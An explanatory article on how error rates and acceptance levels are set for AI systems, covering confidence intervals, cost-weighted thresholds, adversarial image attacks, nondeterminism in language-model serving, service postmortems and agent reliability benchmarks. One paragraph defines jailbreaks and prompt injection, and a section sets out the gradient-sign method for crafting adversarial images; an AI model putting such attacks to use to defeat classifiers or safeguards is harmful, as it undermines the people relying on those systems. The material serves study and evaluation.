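# Unpredictable behaviour in AI systems and how acceptable error rates are set

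## Why learned systems are judged by error rates

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Its developers collect data, such as labelled photographs, patient records or a large body of text, and run a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data. Developers build face matchers, medical image readers, the perception software of driverless cars and the language models behind chatbots this way. Nobody can confirm by reading those numbers that a system will do the right thing in every case, so people can only test it on many cases and count how often it goes wrong. The share of cases it gets wrong is its error rate, and the error rate that an operator or regulator decides to tolerate for a given use is the acceptance level.

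Ordinary software also fails, but engineers can test it against a specification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for US naval aviation, describes the traditional procedure. Engineers specify either the correct output for each input or the method of computation, then verify that the program matches the specification. In tax software, for example, the law fixes the rates, so a wrong bill means that some line of code departs from the law or that someone misread the law.

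No specification exists for a program that picks out pedestrians in camera images. Engineers use learning because nobody knows how to write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian. The choice of a data set and a training objective takes the place of the specification, and Kroll and Berzins ask what the program should then be verified against. They see a partial solution in putting hard limits around the learned part, such as a cap on a robot's speed, and proving that anything it does within those limits is safe. Such proofs rest on assumptions about the surroundings that are hard to check and may stop being true.

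Most of what a learned system does can only be checked by testing it on samples. A sample can't cover every case the system might meet, so a test result estimates how often the system fails but can't prove that it is correct. Systems usually perform worse in real use than in testing, because test data tend to come from the same places as training data. Kroll and Berzins go further and hold that performance in real use is necessarily lower, which seems too strong, since a tester can deliberately pick cases harder than ordinary ones.

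### Three sources of surprise

A system that did well in testing can still surprise its operators because of variation between runs, distribution shift or adversarial inputs, and each of these needs a different kind of measurement.

Non-determinism means that the same input to the same system can give different outputs on different runs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, lists this sampling as a source of variation, alongside small numerical differences in the computation. As a result, a fault can appear in one run and not in the next. An engineer who rewrites an instruction and sees the test score rise cannot tell from one run whether the new wording or chance raised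 it.

An average score doesn't show whether a system fails on the same questions each time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports tests of 22 language models. A set of them averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Results for any single table problem were fairly consistent from run to run, and most of the variation was between problems. Results for a single logic problem varied more from run to run. An operator could perhaps find the table problems that cause failures and keep them away from the system, but this would be harder with the logic problems because the failures are less tied to particular questions.

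Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those in its training or test data. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Shift can also build up after deployment, as when dirt collects on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images slowly changes. This is usually called drift. Even an update to a sensor's software can cause shift. Running the same input many times will not expose the problem, since the system may give the same wrong answer every time. Models also cannot reliably detect that an input is unlike their training data.

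An adversarial input is one that someone chose to make the system fail. Two forms are common with language models. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to help with something the developer trained or configured it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or other material that the system reads. Attackers try one input after another and keep whichever works, whereas natural conditions such as freezing weather occur regardless of how well a classifier handles them.

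### Adversarial images

The clearest evidence that an average error rate is a poor guide to the worst case comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for the smallest change to each image's pixels that would make a network misclassify it. The search covered handwritten digits and other images. It found such a change every time, and the change was usually hard to see. One digit network had a test error of 1.64%. On its training images, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, caused no errors, but chosen changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every image. When the random noise was raised until a person could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly.

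Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples. An attacker can therefore often design such images using a substitute network, without a copy of the system under attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. A simple classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total passes a cut-off. If the weights have average size m, and someone changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. Changes in random directions mostly cancel, so they typically move the total by closer to ε × m × √n. A digit image in this research has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so the chosen changes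 have roughly 28 times the effect of random ones of the same size.

Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same trick to work. Their method computes, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

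Here η is the change to the image, x the image, y its correct label, θ the network's internal numbers and J the measure of error that training tries to reduce. At ε = 0.25, people can still read the digits easily, but the error rate of a simple classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on altered images reduced that error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, so random noise gave almost no protection against deliberately chosen changes.

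Training on altered images, or adversarial training, became the most widely studied defence, and a decade of work on it has reduced the problem considerably without solving it. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets an attacker shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 defended models in *VanillaBench*, and the most robust on this test reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered photographs. The best undefended model scores 99.5% on unaltered photographs, so the defence raises ordinary error from 0.5% to 6.4%, and about a quarter of attacked images are still misclassified. Results are lower on ImageNet, which has far more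 classes. One of the stronger classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scores 79.1% on unaltered images and 53.1% under attack, even though the attacker may shift each pixel only half as far.

Some attacks change what a picture actually shows, so perfect accuracy under attack is the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. It estimates that matching them through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate assumes the training methods of 2024, and a better method could require less computing. Large general-purpose models are also vulnerable. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*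 (2026) describes successful attacks with altered images on systems that include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

Even the 75.28% holds only for an attacker who stays within the pixel allowance and uses a standard package of four attack methods. Someone who paints on a road sign doesn't have to stay within that allowance. An attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, is therefore meaningful only for a stated attacker, setting and number of attempts. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

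### What an error rate has to include

The same discipline applies when no attacker is involved. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim has meaning only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim should hold) and documented evidence. The evidence must include a count of exposures, the occasions on which the system could have failed. Depending on the system, exposures might be counted in miles, hours of work or calls to a software tool.

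One example is a set of 479 "disengagements" from driverless car tests by four companies on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Failure here means that the car left autonomous mode, whether or not it crashed. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of miles driven. Pan and colleagues found that the companies rank differently by events per mile than by raw counts. Rates are even harder to calculate from lists of AI incidents in the news, because hardly anyone records how many times the system worked without incident.

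The definition of failure for an alarm system has to separate false positives (false alarms) from false negatives (misses), because the overall error rate can make a useless device look better than a useful one. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and that an alarm has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It misses 10 patients and raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 without the condition, which makes 505 errors, or about 5%. A device that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of only 1%, even though it would miss all 100 patients with the condition.

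### How much a test can establish

Once the failures and the exposures are on paper, the next problem is chance. If a system fails in a share p̂ of n trials, the textbook 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) works through an example in which 300 cases in 2,000 give a share of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.4% to 16.6%. The 95% means that if many people each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

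The formula breaks down exactly where safety claims tend to live, close to zero. With no failures p̂ is 0, the term under the root vanishes, and the interval has no width at all, as if a clean run of 20 trials had proved the system perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests whose true answer they knew. With 100 questions per test, the nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend, among other options, the Wilson interval:

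(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For no failures in 100 trials it runs from 0 to 3.7%, which is a far more sensible answer than zero.

When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 100 trials, the rule gives 3%, a little under the Wilson figure, because it puts the whole 5% of doubt on the upper side. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons reporting on more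 than 30 patients with no complications. At this level of confidence, a surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

The rule also gives a quick estimate of how many trials are needed to support a safety claim. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to roughly 4.7/n.

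All of this assumes independent trials, but tests of AI systems often break that assumption. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) examines how language models reason in games, using repeated trials that shared a prompt, a game and a history of play. Intervals that accounted for this sharing were wider than Wilson intervals by a median factor of 4.1, and by a factor of 7.6 for the pooled estimate. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, a factor of 4.1 means that about 17 of those trials provided as much information as one independent trial.

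A related mistake is to test a system many times on the same questions and treat the result as its accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all questions of that kind. Repeated runs make estimates of benchmark accuracy more precise, but they help less with generalized accuracy because the test still samples only a few questions. In NIST's results, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

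These intervals also don't account for distribution shift or an attacker, because they measure only the chance variation in drawing cases from one fixed source. The rule of three would have given a very low upper bound on the error rate of the digit network that random noise could not disturb, but that network failed on every image when somebody chose the noise to cause errors.

### Where to put the threshold

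Most alarm systems produce a score, and somebody has to pick a decision threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. When the score is a probability, the best threshold can be calculated exactly if someone can quantify the harm of a miss and of a false alarm.

Let p be the probability of the bad event, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Raising the alarm is a mistake only if the event is not coming, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent is a mistake only if it is coming, so the expected cost of silence is p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

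p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, then F = 1 and M = 49, and the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At that level of risk, 50 alarms would on average include 49 false ones and one real one, so the false alarms together cost as much as the miss they prevent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this reasoning in general form. If correct decisions also have costs, F and M become the extra cost of being wrong rather than right. Acting on the less likely possibility can therefore be the correct choice. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

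Applying the same weights to the 10,000 patients reverses the earlier ranking. Each miss counts as 49 units of harm and each false alarm as 1, so the silent device's 100 misses total 4,900 units. The alarm's 10 misses and 495 false alarms total 985 units, about a fifth as much harm, even though it makes about five times as many errors.

Doctors often use the rule backwards, working out from a threshold someone already uses how bad that person considers a miss compared with a false alarm. A threshold of p implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never made that comparison.

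The cost rule works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often cases turn out to be real. About 2% of the cases it scores at 2%, for example, should be real. As Pan and colleagues point out, a system can be well calibrated but bad at ranking risky cases above safe ones, or the reverse. Elkan describes a family of simple classifiers, naive Bayes, that tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. Suppose that a score of 2% really corresponds to a risk of 10%. An operator who believes a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms would set the threshold at 2%, but that setting would be right only if a miss were as bad as nine.

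Calibration can also fail after deployment even if the system itself does not change. If a model learned from data in which one case in ten was positive, and its new users see one in a hundred, a score of 2% that used to be accurate now corresponds to a risk of about 0.2%. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the scores, which holds if the frequency of positive cases is the only thing that differs. No such correction is available for inputs chosen by an attacker, and confidence scores on those inputs are unreliable. The digit network, for example, was wrong on nine altered images in ten, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

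### Three ways to fix an acceptance level

None of the statistics so far determines what error rate is acceptable. The people who decide usually weigh the consequences of different error rates, require the system to match a comparator's error rate, or set an absolute limit.

Weighing the harms means applying the rule above, or something like it, and accepting whatever error rates give the lowest expected harm. This usefully puts both kinds of mistake on the same scale, but the answer depends on estimates of harm that people dispute and sometimes get wrong. Vickers and colleagues suggest that men's thresholds for a prostate biopsy might range from 10% to 40%, so that one man counts a missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary biopsies and another as equal to one and a half. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* assesses its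 results over thresholds from 5% to 30%, which makes a missed malignancy equal to between 19 and about 2.3 unnecessary referrals. Sometimes the dispute does not matter. In Vickers and colleagues' data on 740 men, choosing whom to biopsy with a statistical model was better than biopsying everyone or no one across almost the whole plausible range of thresholds.

Costs can also be inconsistent without anyone noticing. Elkan found this in a widely available data set on German bank loans, whose cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank's cash flow after a refusal is the same in both cases, so the two costs should have been equal. The error doesn't change the threshold for refusing a loan (a chance of default above one in six), but it makes any total of the bank's gains and losses wrong.

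A comparator is an existing standard, such as a human driver or a pair of radiologists, that the system must at least match. This avoids having to put a price on an injury, but the choice of comparator can determine whether a system is accepted. In Bunzel's review of defended image classifiers, 30 such models averaged 17.9 percentage points lower in ordinary accuracy on ImageNet than the best undefended model, 9.5 points lower than the median undefended model, and 8.5 points lower than an undefended model of the same design. An organisation willing to give up ten points of accuracy for protection against attack would reject these models on the first comparison and accept them on the other two.

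An absolute ceiling is a fixed limit on an error rate, such as a maximum of one miss per hundred true cases, that the system must meet regardless of the alternatives. Ceilings are easy to write into a contract or a law and easy to check against a measured rate. But a ceiling on one kind of error doesn't limit the other kind. An alarm that goes off for all 10,000 patients satisfies any limit on misses, but it produces 9,900 false alarms, which together do about twice as much harm as having no alarm at all. A second ceiling, on false alarms, would rule this out, but there may then be no threshold that satisfies both ceilings. In that case, somebody still has to weigh the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms to decide which ceiling to relax.

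## One prompt run a thousand times on a language-model server

Non-determinism is easiest to study when one model answers one prompt on one server, with no attacker and no change in users. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt a thousand times with settings that should have produced the same answer every time, and got 80 different answers.

### From scores to words

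A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose only two tokens matter, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Many services discard unlikely tokens before the random draw, for example by keeping only the k most probable (top-k sampling). After the draw, the server's software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

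As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at exactly 0, so at that setting the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw. The numbers inside the model don't change between requests, so the same prompt should give the same scores and therefore the same text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and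 the answers diverged further later in the text. Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true.

### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so they round after every addition, and the total can depend on the order in which the scores are added. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order can still change the total. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct one.

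The order of addition changes because the server is also handling other users' requests. A graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so a server groups the requests in progress into a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how batch size affects the arithmetic. Suppose each request requires the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and the GPU has two cores. With one request in the batch, the fastest method is to split the sum between the cores and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both cores stay busy without splitting any sums, so each core handles whole requests, adding the numbers in the order a + b + c + d. The same request can therefore get a slightly different total on a busy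 server than on a quiet one.

Such a difference usually has no visible effect, because the top token is much more probable than the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the arithmetic can put "butter" first. The model chooses each new token based on the text so far, so everything after "butter" may differ too.

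In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then ran them again on a server under load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most diverged again almost immediately.

Parallel processing alone does not normally make a language model's output vary, although a common explanation blames it and leaves out the batch. A GPU's cores can finish in an unpredictable order, and this can change the order of additions in an operation called an atomic add, where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. But language models normally generate text without atomic adds. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*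 (2026) also reports identical results from repeated runs with the same inputs, hardware, software and number format.

If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would give the same answers both times. Each user controls only one of those requests, so the answers look random to that user. Switching to a different kind of chip would not solve this, because servers built on ordinary processors also change their arithmetic with batch size.

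Sometimes the input changes without the user knowing. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines services that add the current date to the model's hidden instructions. In its experiments, repeated runs gave identical outputs once the researchers held that date fixed.

### Which tokens move, and how far scores move with them

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities varied when they ran each test prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, on several models and four types of processor. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were among tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

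Softmax explains the pattern. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the effect on a token's probability depends on how close the choice is. With two competing tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. This is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 and about 0.01δ when p is 0.99, so the same change shifts the probability about 25 times as much in an even choice as in a nearly certain one. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models of very different sizes. They infer that how much a model is affected depends more on how often it is unsure and how long its answers are than on its size. This seems plausible, although they measured probabilities, not the resulting text.

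Benchmark scores usually vary less than the wording of the answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini gave different text about a quarter of the time at temperature 0. But when *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, ran the same model six times on a test of 1,540 questions, the best and worst scores were 0.84 percentage points apart, or 13 questions. Some of that difference may have come from the AI judge that marked the answers.

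In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared individual answers. When the same wording was run twice under greedy decoding, 0.2% to 4.9% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average score.

Some tests are much less stable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, saw accuracy vary by up to 15% over ten runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory. Reasoning models write long chains of working,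 so an early difference can grow. Contests like this also have few questions, and on a 30-question test a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

Evaluators often run small tests several times, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns against counting reruns of the same questions as independent evidence.

### The fix and its price

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. In the four-number example, such a kernel would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the sum has no benefit. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

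They were also slower, because a kernel with a fixed order can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In a separate speed test, a smaller Qwen3 model on one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

Other engineers have since looked for faster methods. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues point out that this mode slows every request in the batch, even if just one user needs it. In their test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second normally and 415 in deterministic mode. Their alternative, which reached 911 tokens a second,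 generates text at full speed and then rechecks only the requests marked as needing determinism, in batches of a fixed size, redoing anything that doesn't match.

*MarginGate* (2026) checks only the steps where the top two tokens have close scores. Checking 15% to 19% of steps was enough to restore identical output on two models. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the fast kernels and fill each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. This gave 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels, but it wastes most of the computation on dummy entries when few real requests are waiting.

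These slowdowns are hard to compare directly because the tests used different models, hardware and workloads, but the doubling of time in the first version can clearly be reduced. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a major Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, and *Detent* (2026) presents a method that runs at close to standard speed. The guarantee is still narrow. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model across GPUs all stay the same.

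### Whether identical answers are worth having

Thinking Machines Lab regards unexplained numerical differences as faults that engineers should find and fix. Its practical case for fixing them is strongest in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored outputs. If the server that generates the outputs and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, the model is in effect learning from the outputs of a slightly different model. In one experiment, this made training collapse. Making the two calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

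Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output is the wrong goal for most uses. They would rather have stable frequencies of outcomes, or stable meaning, than identical text. A language model represents a range of possible answers, which a single answer hides. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 200 tries, an evaluator who looks at one greedy answer will probably miss them. Variation can also improve accuracy, because a system can sample several lines of reasoning and take the most common conclusion.

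Much of this is an argument against relying on one greedy answer, which batch-invariant kernels do not require. LMSYS's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0. Each request can carry a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so an evaluator can use 1,000 seeds to get 1,000 varied answers and later reproduce any of them exactly. The remaining objection is that determinism takes extra computation. Gond and colleagues' approach seems a sensible answer, since it adds that computation only for the requests that need determinism, such as audits and regression tests.

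*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting the output vary and fixing only the properties that the next step of a process depends on. Its example is a coding agent that must make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. Before the agent starts, the operator fixes a list of checks, including that the new behaviour passes its tests, old tests still pass, and no unapproved software library appears. The agent cannot change these checks. Two runs that produce different code can both pass, while a third that works but uses an unapproved library fails.

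The weakness is that somebody has to think of every property that matters. If nobody specifies whether the system should allow lowercase letters in account numbers, one accepted version may allow them and another may not.

None of these forms of stability makes an answer correct. If the model's highest-scoring token had led to a false birthplace, the deterministic server would have given that birthplace all 1,000 times. Rewording the question can also change whether the answer is right, even on a deterministic server. Faghih and colleagues found that two equivalent wordings of a question produced one right answer and one wrong answer in up to 16.4% of cases, compared with at most 4.9% for repeated runs of one wording. An operator therefore has to measure the error rate separately from consistency.

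### Three faults outside the model

A service can also get worse while its model stays the same. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the complaints to three infrastructure faults.

The first fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

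The second was a configuration error that sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the reply.

The third fault affected the choice of tokens. To save time, some servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes it occasionally returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024, written for a separate rounding problem, hid the fault until late August 2025, when engineers fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next. This was much more serious than the split over Feynman's birthplace, because the software could drop a token to which the model had assigned a high probability.

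Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases didn't show the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still receive full marks. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault in 0.8% of requests could lower an average score by at most 0.8 points, which is about the spread *MemCode* found between identical runs. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms.

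Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run quality checks continuously on the servers its customers use. It did not say what rate of degraded answers it would tolerate. It did replace the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency to reduce errors.

A similar episode occurred in spring 2026 despite better tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the product around the model. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the instructions to see the effect of each. They then withdrew the change.

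## Customer-service agents given the same task repeatedly

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it use tools, such as a flight search or a refund form, and feeds the results back so it can choose its next step. The small numerical differences that change the wording of a server's replies can then have larger effects. If two runs call different tools, two customers with the same request may end up with different bookings.

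*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents handle customer-service requests. A second language model plays the customer, who wants, for example, to move to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records in a simulated airline's database, and changes bookings or pays refunds, all under a written policy on what it may do. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state, and the agent passes only if the two match.

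### Two agents with the same average

Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k separate runs. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as programming with automatic tests. An airline customer gets only one run, and a wrong refund stays paid until somebody notices it.

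Both can be estimated from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

Suppose two agents both average 90% over ten tasks. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The other is steady and always solves nine of the tasks but never the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, with almost exactly 100% against the steady agent's 90%.

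In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a different score for the same property, which they call outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the score is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², which is 0.64. The steady agent scores 1, because even the task it never solves has a predictable result. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

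An operator can work around the steady agent's failures, as with the table problems in NIST's tests, provided the requests that fail have something recognisable in common. For example, if the agent can't handle bookings paid for with two vouchers, the software can send all such bookings to a human. The erratic agent's failures have no such pattern. Allowing it a second attempt would raise its success rate to 99%, but only if something detected the first failure before it did any damage.

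### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People usually get more than 90% of GAIA right.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos, missing capitals and abbreviations such as "pls". In other runs, the researchers renamed the fields in the tools' replies and changed the date formats, or made tool calls fail with timeouts and server errors. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken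 rules. An earlier version with 14 models took 500 full benchmark runs, according to the group's summary, *New Paper*.

From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same result across runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the task |
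| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of runs with no broken rule; severity of the violations in the other runs |

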